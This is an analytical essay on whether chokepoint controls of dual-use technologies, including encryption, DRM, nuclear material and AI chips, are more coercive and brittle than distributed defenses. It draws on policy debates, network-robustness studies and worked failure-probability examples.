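# Coercion and brittleness in the control of dual-use technology: central chokepoints and distributed defenses

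## The claim and the four regimes that test it

A dual-use technology has both valuable ordinary uses and seriously harmful ones. The term's older, narrower sense covers goods with both civilian and military uses. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) calls AI dual-use in that sense and also "more broadly, toward beneficial and harmful ends".

Ammonium nitrate is an everyday dual-use technology. Farmers spread it on fields as fertilizer, and in 1995 Timothy McVeigh used it in the truck bomb that killed 168 people in Oklahoma City. Encryption, which scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it, protects online shopping and bank transfers, but criminals also use it to hide their conversations from the police. A bomb takes a great deal of fertilizer, so a seller may notice an odd order, but anyone can copy encryption software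 almost for free, so one leak is enough to supply everyone.

Governments and companies that want the ordinary uses of a dual-use technology without the harm have two broad strategies. Nonproliferation limits who can obtain the technology. It usually works through a chokepoint that users must pass through, such as a scarce material, a few suppliers or a key holder, where one authority can permit or refuse access. Resilience is a society's capacity to withstand harm, adapt to it and recover, whoever holds the technology. It depends on distributed defense, in which many separate actors protect the places where harm would occur, so that no single failure exposes everyone. Requiring a licence to buy ammonium nitrate is a nonproliferation measure, and putting concrete barriers in front of public buildings is a resilience measure.

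Critics of nonproliferation claim that control at a chokepoint is more coercive and more brittle than distributed defense. Coercive control works by force, penalty or denial, and restricts people who have done no harm. Brittle protection works well until a single failure removes most of it at once.

### Kapoor and Narayanan's argument

The strongest recent statement of the claim is about AI. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, make it in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, a May 2026 essay for the Knight Institute at Columbia University. In a figure caption, they call nonproliferation "brittle because it relies on a single chokepoint" and add that resilience "distributes defenses across society".

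Kapoor and Narayanan were answering the journalist Derek Thompson. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), Thompson praised their earlier essay, *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), which treats AI as a general-purpose technology like electricity and the internet, and then asked what would follow if the essay were wrong. His answer left room for the government to stop companies from selling AI products it judged too dangerous. Kapoor and Narayanan call such measures extraordinary, meaning that they tend to be precautionary, to burden people who did not cause the harm, and to bypass ordinary lawmaking.

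Kapoor and Narayanan first object to how much such measures demand. Nuclear nonproliferation took a treaty, an international inspectorate, decades of diplomacy and at times military confrontation. They grant that states could at least partly enforce it, because a nuclear weapon depends on enriched uranium, which is hard to get. They argue that AI has no equivalent. Researchers know the core techniques, rival states can match the leading systems within months, and some developers publish open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone with suitable hardware can run. A government determined to stop AI from spreading would have to license releases, restrict open-weight models and perhaps limit paid remote access. Kapoor and Narayanan ask supporters of control to say in advance where they would stop, and expect the demands to keep growing if they cannot.

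The worry extends past AI. States did not have to rebuild the nuclear regime every few years, but engineers keep producing new dual-use digital tools, and each could prompt a new argument for government power over what people may build and publish. One historical example is a bill that Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced after the Oklahoma City bombing. Its first draft would have made it a crime to distribute any bomb-making information on the internet. Congress eventually passed a narrower version that applied only to people who knowingly aided a crime.

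They look to cybersecurity for the alternative. When worms, programs that copy themselves from machine to machine, began to cause billions of dollars in damage, the response that worked was to improve the machines. Companies paid outsiders to report flaws, strengthened browsers and operating systems, automated their testing and got better at issuing patches. For years, fuzzers, which feed software huge numbers of odd inputs until something breaks, have searched for flaws on a scale no person can match. Anyone could download them, and defenders made them standard tools. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the transition was painful and that, for a while, teenagers could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines.

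They also explain why governments neglect resilience. It requires legislation, money and cooperation among many agencies, and the US federal government is bad at all of this. Restricting a few AI companies requires only the executive branch, and people find it satisfying to put the burden on the firms that built the risky product. This admission somewhat weakens their side of the comparison, because a defense that needs action from hundreds of institutions can fail if most of them never act.

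They do not oppose every control, either. They describe US export controls on AI chips as a modest step, and they think a delay of some months is useful if defenders spend it preparing. They object to nonproliferation as the main defense, since one technical advance that made capable models cheap to train could undo it. Earlier, in *AI as Normal Technology*, they listed other shocks that could do the same, including a leak of a model's parameters, and warned that keeping restrictions effective would take "increasingly draconian measures".

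Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, reached a similar verdict in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025). She argues that a strict regime would be "both ineffective and freedom-damaging" because the cost of reproducing any given AI capability falls so quickly after it first appears. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, has promoted a related program called defensive acceleration. In *d/acc* (2025), he describes it as building technologies that favor defense without handing more power to central authorities.

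### The case for controlling access

Opponents of the claim think that some capabilities are too dangerous to spread, however well society prepares. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) makes this argument most clearly. It was written by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, who used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI.

They want a dual-use technology to spread widely if it helps defenders more than attackers. If it favors attackers but the damage stays local, they regard restriction as debatable. They insist on limits only if it favors attackers and the damage can grow to catastrophic scale.

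They put AI that can help engineer a pathogen or attack a power grid in that last group. A virus copies itself faster than researchers can develop a cure. Operators of grids and water plants may leave software unpatched for years because the system cannot stop running or the supplier has gone out of business, and an attacker needs only one hole that they missed. The authors therefore want states to treat advanced AI chips much as they treat enriched uranium, by tracking the chips and stopping smugglers. They also want companies to guard the parameters of dangerous models and build in safeguards that detect and block malicious use.

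Hendrycks and colleagues aim to stop terrorist groups and small pariah states, and consider it implausible that a company could keep its secrets from a superpower. They say that the security features they propose for chips "are not intended to achieve perfect security". That answers part of the charge of brittleness, since a control that always lets some cases through can still be effective against the rest. On model parameters, though, they agree with their critics that publication spreads the capability irreversibly. Kapoor and Narayanan take this as a reason to build defenses that do not depend on secrecy, while Hendrycks and colleagues take it as a reason to guard the parameters better. They disagree about whether downstream defenses could cope after a leak. Kapoor and Narayanan think such defenses could provide much of the protection against biological weapons, because an attacker still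 needs materials, specialized equipment and practical skill that no model supplies.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom goes further than Hendrycks and colleagues. *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) considers the possibility that, at some level of technology, civilization is almost certain to be devastated by default. Bostrom argues that stabilizing such a world would require "greatly amplified capacities for preventive policing and global governance". Someone who accepts this concedes that control would be highly coercive but may still think it worth having.

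### Two halves and a comparison

Bostrom's position shows why the claim needs to be split into three parts. The first is that control at a chokepoint is coercive, the second is that it is brittle, and the third is that it is worse than distributed defense on both counts. Any of these could be true while the others were false.

Control can be coercive without being brittle. Suppose a state stationed an inspector in every fertilizer warehouse and jailed anyone who sold without a permit. This would restrict many innocent farmers, but one corrupt inspector would compromise only one warehouse. Brittleness can also arise without coercion. Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* gives the example of worms that spread through Windows computers in the 2000s because so many machines shared the same flaws. No authority had forced people to run Windows, yet a single flaw could expose a large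 share of them.

Calling a control brittle is also a narrower criticism than calling it ineffective, though critics often conflate the two. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, contend that Washington's export controls will not keep frontier AI from spreading. They wrote just as the government was dropping its controls on Anthropic's Fable model, an episode that Froman, in *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance*, and Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable model is back*, discuss. If Graylin and Rosenwasser are right, such controls are ineffective but not necessarily brittle. A control that leaks from the start, or weakens a little each year as costs fall, never collapses suddenly, as a brittle one would. Toner is mainly concerned with this gradual weakening. Kapoor and Narayanan describe both gradual and sudden failure, writing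 in one place of constant erosion and in another of a dam that breaks.

Comparing central controls with distributed defenses requires separate evidence, because a control may be harsh and fragile and still be the better choice if distributed defense would fail against the same harm. Distributed defense can also be coercive, as with a law that used fines to make every hospital patch its software, spreading protection across thousands of institutions.

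It is sometimes unclear which strategy a measure belongs to. Companies that make DNA to order can screen orders for parts of dangerous pathogens and refuse them. Kapoor and Narayanan, and also Toner, recommend better screening as resilience, while Hendrycks and colleagues cite the same screening as a model for their nonproliferation program. Both descriptions are reasonable. Screening is a form of resilience with respect to AI because it protects society whether or not the attacker had help from AI. It is also a chokepoint for DNA, since a limited number of suppliers decide who gets what.

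The best-known statement of the claim, by Kapoor and Narayanan, is about AI, and their remarks on uranium imply that some chokepoints hold better than others. The claim about dual-use technology in general is more ambitious, and the evidence for it has to come from elsewhere.

### The four regimes

Most of that evidence comes from four older attempts at control. Three concern things that can be copied, and one concerns a scarce metal. The controller is a government in some cases and a private company in others.

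The US government long treated strong encryption as a weapon under its export rules. In the early 1990s, companies needed a State Department licence to sell such software abroad, and officials could penalize anyone who released it without permission. The government applied this control at the border, but it also proposed building a means of access into encryption products so that investigators could read private messages.

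Digital rights management, or DRM, controls the copying of films, music, books and software. Copyright owners encrypt their works and restrict the decryption keys to devices and programs that enforce their terms, such as a ban on copying a disc. The chokepoint is therefore the key inside the licensed player. Laws such as the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 penalize people who break these controls.

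Nuclear safeguards apply to fissile material, the enriched uranium or plutonium needed to build a nuclear weapon. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, states without nuclear weapons let inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency verify that material in their civilian programs stays there. Exporting countries coordinate export restrictions through the Nuclear Suppliers Group, so the regime controls both the production of the material and its movement across borders.

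Internet censorship and platform moderation control what people can read and post. A government censors by ordering network operators to block particular sites, or by filtering traffic where it enters the country, as China does. A platform such as Facebook or YouTube moderates on its own servers, where its staff and software remove posts and suspend accounts under company rules and the laws of the countries where it operates.

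## What a chokepoint is and when controlling it is coercive

A chokepoint exists only if users of a technology cannot easily avoid it and one authority, or a few acting together, controls access to it. The world oil market has no chokepoint because, as Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman (2019) observe in *Weaponized Interdependence*, it is too diversified for any single point to control it. A buyer refused by one seller can therefore usually find another.

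Control of a chokepoint is more coercive when it binds more people, when they cannot go elsewhere, and when they did not agree to it. These conditions vary with what makes the chokepoint hard to avoid.

### Four kinds of chokepoint

Enriched uranium is a chokepoint because it is scarce. James Acton, in *On the Regulation of Dual-Use Nuclear Technology*, counted only fourteen states with enrichment plants in the mid-2010s, and estimated that developing the technology would cost at least a few hundred million dollars. Controls on enrichment therefore bind few people directly. A determined state can still get around them, as Iran, Pakistan and North Korea did by building centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, from designs taken illicitly from the European consortium Urenco. Most states, though, accepted the controls when they joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

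The chokepoint for advanced AI chips is the small number of suppliers. Asterisk's *How We Can Regulate AI* counted fewer than two dozen plants worldwide that could make them. In January 2025 the US government used this position to sort other countries into tiers. According to *The AI Diffusion Framework* from CSIS, a Washington think tank, countries in the top tier could buy almost freely, while those in the middle faced caps. Companies in the middle tier could import more if they cut supply-chain ties with China and met strict compliance standards. These countries had never agreed to the rule, which Washington later dropped, and few could have found another supplier. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that the United States and China control about 90 percent of the computing power behind the most advanced AI. However, buyers with enough money and time can build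 their own supply, and China began to plan for this after the US moved to exclude the Chinese firm ZTE from global supply chains.

A network intermediary gets its position from its users. SWIFT, the service banks use to send each other payment instructions, had about 500 member firms in 22 countries in 1977 and served some 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries by 2016. Each bank that joined made the service more useful to the next, and a bank that left would have lost its link to all the others. The banks agreed to join, but for messaging, and their customers had no say in whether governments could use the service to enforce sanctions.

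The remaining kind of chokepoint is built on purpose, like the decryption key inside a licensed film player. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) includes a similar idea for AI chips, called offline licensing, in which a chip would run only while its owner held a current licence. Whoever holds the keys can impose terms on every owner of the device, and an owner who objects has to break the lock or buy something else. Buyers agree in a thin sense, since few of them read the terms they accept.

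### Cutting off and watching

Farrell and Newman describe two powers that a state gains by controlling a hub, a point in a network through which most of the traffic passes. The chokepoint effect is the power to cut others off by limiting or penalizing their use of the hub. The panopticon effect is the power to watch what passes through it, and is named after Jeremy Bentham's design for a building in which a few people could observe everyone else. In *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, Drezner (2020) defines weaponized interdependence as a condition in which an actor can exploit its position in a network to gain a bargaining advantage over others.

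Governments have used SWIFT both to collect information and to cut off banks. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the US Treasury obtained payment records from SWIFT by subpoena. In 2012, SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks after the European Union prohibited it from serving them.

To use either power, a state needs legal authority over the hub and suitable institutions at home. On the internet, the United States met these conditions for only one of them. Much of the world's traffic ran through American cables and companies, so its intelligence agencies could collect a great deal of information, but no American institution could order those companies to cut other countries out of the network. The collection sometimes went beyond what the law allowed, and Justice Department lawyers eventually found one surveillance program, STELLARWIND, illegal.

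Cutting off access hurts the people the state excludes, while watching covers everyone who uses the hub, including people the state will never exclude. Watching alone is not coercive control, because it denies nobody anything. But the controller can use what it learns to decide whom to penalize later, and people who know they are watched may avoid lawful activities that could attract attention. Users can leave a hub if its controller abuses it. Farrell and Newman expect states to stay only as long as the benefits outweigh the drawbacks, and note that Russia and European governments had begun to explore payment systems outside American control.

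### A measure of coerciveness

In their Knight Institute essay, Kapoor and Narayanan give three marks of an extraordinary intervention: it guards against harm that has not yet happened, it burdens people who did not cause the harm, and it bypasses ordinary lawmaking. They treat these marks as a spectrum. An intervention can be extraordinary without having all three, but the more it has, the stronger the justification it needs. They also count a precaution as more extraordinary if a less restrictive alternative was available.

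These marks can measure coerciveness if we also ask about reach and appeal. Reach is the number of people a control binds and how much of their lives it touches. Licences to buy ammonium nitrate and licences to buy computers would both be precautionary and burden innocent people, but computer licences would burden almost everyone. Appeal is a person's chance of getting someone independent to reverse a wrong decision. Woodward and Rogoyski report that customers in allied countries had no contractual remedy after a US directive in June 2026 led Anthropic to withdraw two models worldwide.

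Bypassing normal process fits the list slightly awkwardly, because a legislature can follow normal process and still pass a very harsh law. This mark mostly shows how accountable a controller is, so it helps to separate coercive controls from authoritarian ones. A control is central if one authority decides, and strict if it allows few exceptions. It is authoritarian if it is coercive, reaches widely, and is run by a controller with little accountability to the people it binds. The three cases below show that a control can have some of these properties without others.

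| | Treaty inspectorate for nuclear material | School vaccination requirement | Platform's terms of service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precautionary? | Yes | Yes | Sometimes |
| Burdens people who did no harm? | Yes | Yes | Sometimes |
| Bypasses normal process? | No, states ratify the treaty | No, legislatures pass it | The company writes the rules alone |
| Reach | Nuclear programs of member states | Families with school-age children | Everyone with an account |
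| Appeal | Agency's board, then arbitrators | Exemptions and courts | Mostly the company itself |

The International Atomic Energy Agency is central and strict, and it inspects even states that have broken no rule. But it coerces those states only mildly, because they chose to join and can withdraw from the Non-Proliferation Treaty on three months' notice, as North Korea announced it would in 2003. The nuclear regime also coerces states that never consented to it, as when exporting countries agree among themselves to refuse sensitive goods to a state that never joined the treaty.

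The vaccination requirement is almost the reverse. Thousands of clinics carry it out, so most children stay protected if one batch is bad or one doctor is negligent. Yet it is plainly coercive, because a healthy child who has infected nobody can lose a place at school. Defenders reply that the protection works only if enough people take part. Americans have argued about such rules in legislatures and courts for more than a century, and in 1905 the Supreme Court upheld a five-dollar fine on a man who refused a smallpox vaccination. This accountability to legislatures and courts is a good reason not to call the rule authoritarian, even though it reaches millions of families.

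Terms of service are harder to judge. One company writes them, and it can remove a user without going to court. But the user accepted the terms and can close the account, so the coercion is mild wherever a good substitute exists. Often there is none, since another social network is of little use unless your friends join it too. A trader who finds all her customers through one app has accepted the same terms as someone who posts holiday photos there, but she has much more to lose if the company closes her account.

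### Uranium and chips

Kapoor and Narayanan contrast AI with uranium mainly to explain why controlling AI would be hard, while other critics of strict limits on AI chips use the contrast to explain why such control would be coercive. In large quantities, uranium has two main uses, bombs and electricity, so inspectors can monitor the uranium without monitoring the countless ways people use electricity. They can also look for missing material by measuring it because, as Acton explains, the uranium-235 that enters an enrichment plant must equal the amount in the product plus the amount in the waste.

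A chip is itself a general-purpose good. The same chips can train a model that designs medicines or one that helps an attacker, and an inspector cannot tell which by counting them. Someone has to look at the computing, and so at the user's work, as if controlling uranium required checking what every household had plugged in. This argument assumes that the danger shows up only in the computing, and that nobody can check the computing without exposing it. Supporters of chip controls dispute both assumptions.

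Much of the recent dispute is about Plan A, a proposal in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* for the United States and China to delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, until 2040. Chip factories, large buyers and data centers would register with their governments and submit to inspection. Eventually either country could shut down the other's data centers remotely. Scott Alexander's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, defends the plan by comparing it to the US rules for addictive medicines such as Xanax. Drug factories and pharmacies also have to register and accept inspections, yet a month's supply costs about $14 and most people never notice the rules.

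Alexander distinguishes a rule's direct effects from the effects of enforcing it. Banning cocaine stopped some people from buying it, but enforcing the ban also led to no-knock raids and drug cartels. He expects chip rules to have few such enforcement effects, because there are only a few chip companies and they are large. Ordinary laptops and phones would need no licence. An H100, a chip made for AI, costs about $40,000, and by the plan's estimate, training one leading model on consumer devices would take 5 to 10 percent of all the phones and computers in the world.

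He concedes that the plan would ban the training of new open-weight models after 2030 and might tax consumer devices if production grew very fast. His comparison with medicines has a weakness, because the rules for controlled drugs do follow the product to its user. Pharmacies have to enter each sale in a database that every doctor in the state can consult.

*AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary of Plan A, estimates that about 99 percent of AI-relevant computing is in large data centers that governments could declare to each other, and that verification would add perhaps 0.1 to 1 percent to the cost of each new one. This concentration makes Plan A cheap to enforce without restricting personal laptops. It also creates the biggest problem for Alexander's defense, because people use AI by sending requests to those same data centers.

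*AI 2040 is it actually a deal*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, points out that the plan's monitoring equipment would let governments read this traffic as plain text. The plan reserves some computing for services that keep no record of what users type, but if every limit in the plan were reached, only about one chip in a thousand would carry even a partial guarantee of this kind. Each country could retaliate if the other cheated on training, but no similar threat would hold either to the promise of privacy. One of the plan's authors replied that surveillance would probably be worse without a deal, and that the plan would still work with more private computing and no ban on open-weight models. That may be right, but the plan would still give governments the means to monitor users.

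Alexander also argues that the Trump administration imposed similar checks in January 2026, including a requirement that chipmakers verify their customers, and that hardly anyone objected. Those checks were part of a policy for selling certain chips to China. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) describes the new rule as a more flexible way of reviewing licences. A condition on particular exports is much narrower than inspections of every large data center, so the lack of protest does not show that people would accept Plan A.

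A chip registry on its own would be much less intrusive, since it would record only who owns each advanced chip and where it is. The Chip Security Act, which was going through Congress in April 2026 according to Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026), is meant to stop exporters from diverting chips to China. The CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for the act, says the act's location checks would confirm a chip's approximate region without revealing what it was computing. This is similar to how inspectors count uranium. But because a registry would not record what chips compute, it could not distinguish a hospital's model from an attacker's. Asterisk therefore pairs it with a requirement that anyone using large numbers of chips prove that their models meet safety standards, which somebody would have to check by examining the computing.

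Engineers may find a way to verify how chips are used without exposing the data. *Keep the Future Human* argues that AI chips are easier to manage than uranium because manufacturers can build security features into them, as they already do with phones. The Institute for Progress' *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification* describes hardware that could produce reliable evidence of how a developer had used its chips while keeping the data private, and considers software-only methods far too expensive for now. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) concludes that, with serious effort, states could verify compliance with rules for data centers within a few years, but would first have to develop and install special hardware. If this works, the uranium comparison will be a much weaker objection to chip controls, at least in data centers.

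The reach of chip controls may also grow over time. Al Ramiah and colleagues, who want to cap the computing used in training, accept that better algorithms will make any fixed cap outdated. Each time regulators lowered the cap, they would have to regulate smaller data centers and more owners. By contrast, the IAEA treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235, in highly enriched form, as roughly enough for a bomb, and better software does not reduce that amount very much. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would go beyond hardware and prohibit some research, which would also restrict scientists who have never bought chips.

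### What the definitions settle

Part of the claim that central controls are more coercive is true by definition. Nonproliferation limits who can obtain a technology before anyone has done harm, so it is always precautionary. At a chokepoint, it also makes innocent users pass the same check as dangerous ones, so it always puts some burden on people who are not responsible for the harm. But a chokepoint can also be used to punish past conduct, as when a payment network expels a bank for laundering money.

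How heavy a burden a chokepoint imposes depends on how many people pass through it, whether they can go elsewhere, and whether the controller has to watch them to do its job. Uranium and chips differ greatly in these respects. Evidence beyond the definitions is needed to establish the size of the burden, and to show that controllers bypass legislatures, refuse appeals or widen their powers over the years.

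The claim that controlling a chokepoint is more coercive than distributed defense needs evidence, because distributed defense can be voluntary or compulsory. A company that pays outsiders to report flaws in its software coerces nobody, while a vaccination requirement can bind far more people than a control on enrichment plants. A fair comparison would require measuring how much compulsion each strategy needs to give the same protection against the same harm.

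## What brittleness is, with a numerical comparison

A brittle protection loses most of its effect in one failure, while a ductile one loses only a little with each failure. Security experts borrowed both words from engineers, who call mild steel ductile because it bends before it breaks under a heavy load, and glass brittle because it shatters.

*Homeland Insecurity* (2002), a magazine profile of the security expert Bruce Schneier, describes good systems as ones that "stretch and sag before breaking". Schneier thought that planners after the September 11 attacks cared too much about how strong a measure was and too little about how it would fail. Even a very strong protection can be brittle. In 1999, FBI agents found an encrypted file on the computer of Nicodemo Scarfo, whom they suspected of involvement in illegal gambling in New Jersey. They secretly installed a tool that recorded the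 passphrase as Scarfo typed it, which let them decrypt the file without breaking the cipher.

Schneier blames secrecy for much of this. The nineteenth-century cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs held that a cipher should stay safe even if the enemy knows exactly how it works, so that only the key has to be secret. Schneier applies the idea to security in general and concludes that leaking any one secret a system depends on can defeat it. The decryption key inside a film player is such a secret, and the manufacturer has to include it in every player it sells.

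### Brittle, weak, porous and short-lived

A weak protection never works well, so its performance cannot fall far. In 2002, airports were testing cameras that compared passengers' faces with a terrorist watch list. The manufacturer of one system said it was wrong 0.68 percent of the time. Boston's Logan Airport had served 25 million passengers the year before, so at that rate the cameras would have flagged up to 170,000 innocent people a year, or almost 500 a day. Guards would soon have ignored the alarms, even if no terrorist had tried to defeat the cameras.

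A porous protection constantly lets some cases through but still works for the rest, as credit cards do. By 2002, thieves were selling 5,000 stolen card numbers for $1,000, and Schneier believed that every reader of the profile carried a card whose number had been stolen. People went on using cards because a stolen number exposes one account and the bank can replace the number. Schneier contrasted this with proposals to use a thumbprint for everything from credit to medical records to starting a car. A thief who copied the print could use it for all of these, and the victim could not replace it.

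A short-lived protection works for a while and then fades, as a flu vaccine does when the virus changes. Toner expects controls on AI to fade like this. Such controls can still be useful because defenders can prepare during the adaptation buffer, the time between a dangerous capability's first appearance and its wide availability. A brittle control is harder to plan around because it might last for decades or fail tomorrow.

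*Brittle System Analysis* defines brittleness as a system's performance within its design limits (hardness) divided by its performance outside them (ductility). Suppose a gate stops 99 percent of attempts while its lock is secret and none after the secret gets out. Its ductility is zero, so its brittleness is infinite. Three separate layers of defense that each stop 70 percent of the attempts that reach them would together stop 97.3 percent, slightly less than the gate. But they are much less brittle, because two layers still stop 91 percent if the third fails completely, and a single remaining layer stops 70 percent.

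A brittle protection can also fail either closed or open. A few months after the September 11 attacks, a concession worker ran through a metal detector at Seattle's airport and disappeared onto the train between terminals. The authorities quickly identified the worker, but they still had to empty every terminal and screen everyone again. The checkpoint failed closed, because one mistake stopped all the passengers. A system whose key leaks fails open, because it lets everyone in. Critics of nonproliferation mostly worry about controls that fail open, although the best-known research on centralization and fragility is about systems that fail closed.

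### Networks built around hubs

*Error and attack tolerance of complex networks*, a 2000 paper by the Notre Dame physicists Albert, Jeong and Barabási, compared two kinds of simulated network. Each had 10,000 points, called nodes, joined by 20,000 links. In one, links joined nodes at random, so most nodes had about four. In the other, new nodes tended to attach to nodes that already had many links, which produced a few hubs with very many links and left most nodes with only a few. Physicists call such a network scale-free.

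The physicists then removed nodes, either at random, to imitate accidental faults, or starting with the best connected, to imitate an attack. They measured the average number of steps from one node to another. In the hub network, removing 5 percent of the nodes at random did not change this distance, but removing the 5 percent with the most links doubled it. In the evenly wired network, it hardly mattered which nodes they removed, since all were about equally important.

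Under attack, the hub network broke into small fragments after losing about 18 percent of its nodes. The evenly wired network broke up at about 28 percent, whether it lost nodes to faults or attacks. Random faults never broke up the hub network, which only shrank slowly as single nodes dropped off. Hubs therefore made the network more resistant to random faults but more vulnerable to attack.

Real networks were more fragile than the simulated ones. The physicists used a map of the Internet with 6,209 nodes, each a network with its own operator. Removing 2.5 percent of the nodes at random had no effect on the distances between those that remained. Removing the best-connected 2.5 percent more than tripled those distances, and removing the best-connected 3 percent or so broke the network apart. A sample of 325,729 web pages broke apart after the best-connected 6.7 percent were removed.

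This is good evidence that a system can be robust against random failures and brittle against deliberate attacks, but it has serious limits as a model of policy. *Robustness and resilience of complex networks* (2025), a review of the field, points out that such studies assume a system must be globally connected to work. That is reasonable for a payment network like SWIFT. But a nonproliferation control works by refusing access, and it typically fails when someone gets around the authority. What happens next depends on whether that person can pass the technology on, which the network model does not represent.

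The physics may also be wrong about particular networks. *Towards a Theory of Scale-Free Graphs* (Li, Alderson and colleagues, 2005) reports that the core of the Internet is a mesh of high-capacity routers, the machines that direct traffic, with few links each. The best-connected routers are therefore not necessarily its weak point. This does not directly contradict the figures from Albert and colleagues, who mapped operators rather than routers, but it shows that a finding about one map of the Internet may not hold for another.

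Electricity grids are a useful test because engineers can simulate how power flows through them. *Do topological models provide good information about electricity infrastructure vulnerability?* (Hines, Cotilla-Sanchez and Blumsack, 2010) simulated 40 areas of the grid in eastern North America. Removing the ten nodes that carried the most power caused an average blackout of 72 percent, against 20 percent for ten nodes chosen at random. This supports the idea that attacks on hubs do more damage. In individual simulations, however, the loss of connections was a poor guide to the size of the blackout. Many disturbances that cut nodes off from less than a tenth of the generators still caused very large blackouts, because lines that took on extra power overloaded and shut off in turn.

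Designers can also make a network less brittle without removing its hubs. *Mitigation of Malicious Attacks on Networks* (2011) found that scale-free networks resist attack much better if they have an "onion-like" structure, with a core of interconnected hubs surrounded by rings of less connected nodes. The study tested its approach on the European power grid and the Internet. The brittleness of a centralized system therefore depends on how its nodes are connected as well as on how many hubs it has.

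### One gate or three layers

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that 200 people, acting independently, each try once to obtain a dangerous technology and do harm with it. A society could rely on a single gate that stops 99 percent of them. Or it could let anyone have the technology and rely on three independent layers of defense where harm would occur, each of which stops 70 percent of the attempts that reach it.

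If the technology cannot be copied, so that each person has to get their own supply, the gate does better. It lets through 1 percent of 200 people, or 2 on average. An attempt gets past all three layers with probability 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.027, so the layers let through 5.4 people on average. Kapoor and Narayanan attribute the brittleness of nonproliferation to its single point of control. The gate also has a single point of control, but here it is porous rather than brittle, because a breach admits one person and the gate continues to block others.

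Suppose the technology can be copied, and the first person to get through the gate publishes it, so that everyone who tries later succeeds. The chance that the gate is still intact after k attempts is 0.99^k, so the kth attempt succeeds with probability 1 − 0.99^k. Over 200 attempts, the expected number of successes is 200 − 99 × (1 − 0.99^200), or about 114, which is 57 times as many as the same gate would let through without copying.

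The results vary widely around the average. In about 13 percent of runs, the gate holds throughout and nobody gets through. In half of all runs, someone has broken it by the 69th attempt. When it breaks, about 132 people get through on average. After 50 failed attempts, an official could not tell whether the gate would hold for the rest of the run.

Schneier (2016), in *Class Breaks*, calls a failure like this a class break, meaning a flaw that defeats a whole class of systems at once. His example is door locks. A burglar who picks a mechanical lock has to start again at the next door, while someone who finds a design flaw in a hotel's electronic locks can make a card that opens all of them and publish the method for unskilled people to use. He compares the change to the difference between burglaries, which hit a few houses each year, and floods, which hit every house in town or none. Insurers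 can handle both, but attackers, unlike floods, can study defenses before choosing a target.

Schneier's example also shows how the layers could be brittle. Here, a leak of the technology does not damage them, because they protect targets and do not depend on secrecy. But if thousands of hospitals all used the same electronic lock, one published method of opening it would work at every hospital.

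### Layers that fail together

The argument for layered defenses depends on multiplying their failure rates. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) gives an extreme example. If ten safety techniques each fail one time in ten, and they fail independently, the chance that all ten fail together is one in ten billion. If the techniques share a weakness, that chance could be far higher.

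A common-mode failure is one cause that defeats several supposedly independent defenses together. If something disables all three layers in the example at once 10 percent of the time, the average number of people who get through rises from 5.4 to about 25, with the common-mode failures accounting for 20 of them. The average is the same whether the layers have a 10 percent chance of being down for each attempt separately or for all 200 together. But if they are down for all 200, everyone gets through, and the distributed defense fails as suddenly as the gate.

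Adding more layers barely helps. A fourth would lower the average from about 25 to 21.5, and no number of layers could bring it below 20. Wilkening (1999), in *A Simple Model for Calculating Ballistic Missile Defense Effectiveness*, found the same kind of limit in missile defense. His formula multiplies the chance that no common-mode failure occurs by the chance that at least one interceptor hits. If radar loses track of 5 percent of warheads, at least 5 percent will get through whether the defense fires four interceptors at each warhead or ten.

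A single unexpected problem can also make every interceptor less likely to hit. When Wilkening wrote, designers expected each interceptor to hit 80 to 85 percent of the time. In the 1991 Gulf War, American Patriot interceptors apparently hit between 9 and 25 percent of the time, or even less, far below what engineers had estimated. Iraq's missiles were so badly made that they swerved and shed fragments, which confused the defense.

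Independence is hard to achieve even when people try. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson tested a method in which several teams write the same program separately and the computer follows the majority. They had 27 students at two universities each write a program to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor, told them not to discuss it, and ran the programs on a million random test cases. The programs were very reliable, and six never failed. But two or more failed on the same test 1,255 times, while Knight and Leveson's statistics imply that independent programs would have done so only about 126 times. In two tests, eight programs failed together.

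About half of the faults appeared in more than one program, and students at both universities shared them. Four students assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is equivalent to comparing the angles, which is true in theory but not when a computer rounds the numbers. Knight and Leveson warned that their result might not extend to other programs, and it does not give a rate of joint failure for hospitals or border posts. It suggests that people who never meet can make the same mistakes because the same parts of a problem are hard. Still, 1,255 joint failures in a million tests is a low rate, and defenses can be useful even when their failures are far from independent.

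Shared mistakes may become more common as more defenders rely on the same AI models. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) considers software that AI writes, defends and tests. If similar models do all three jobs, the model testing the software will miss the same flaws as the model that wrote it. The paper cites evidence that different models' errors become more alike as the models become more capable.

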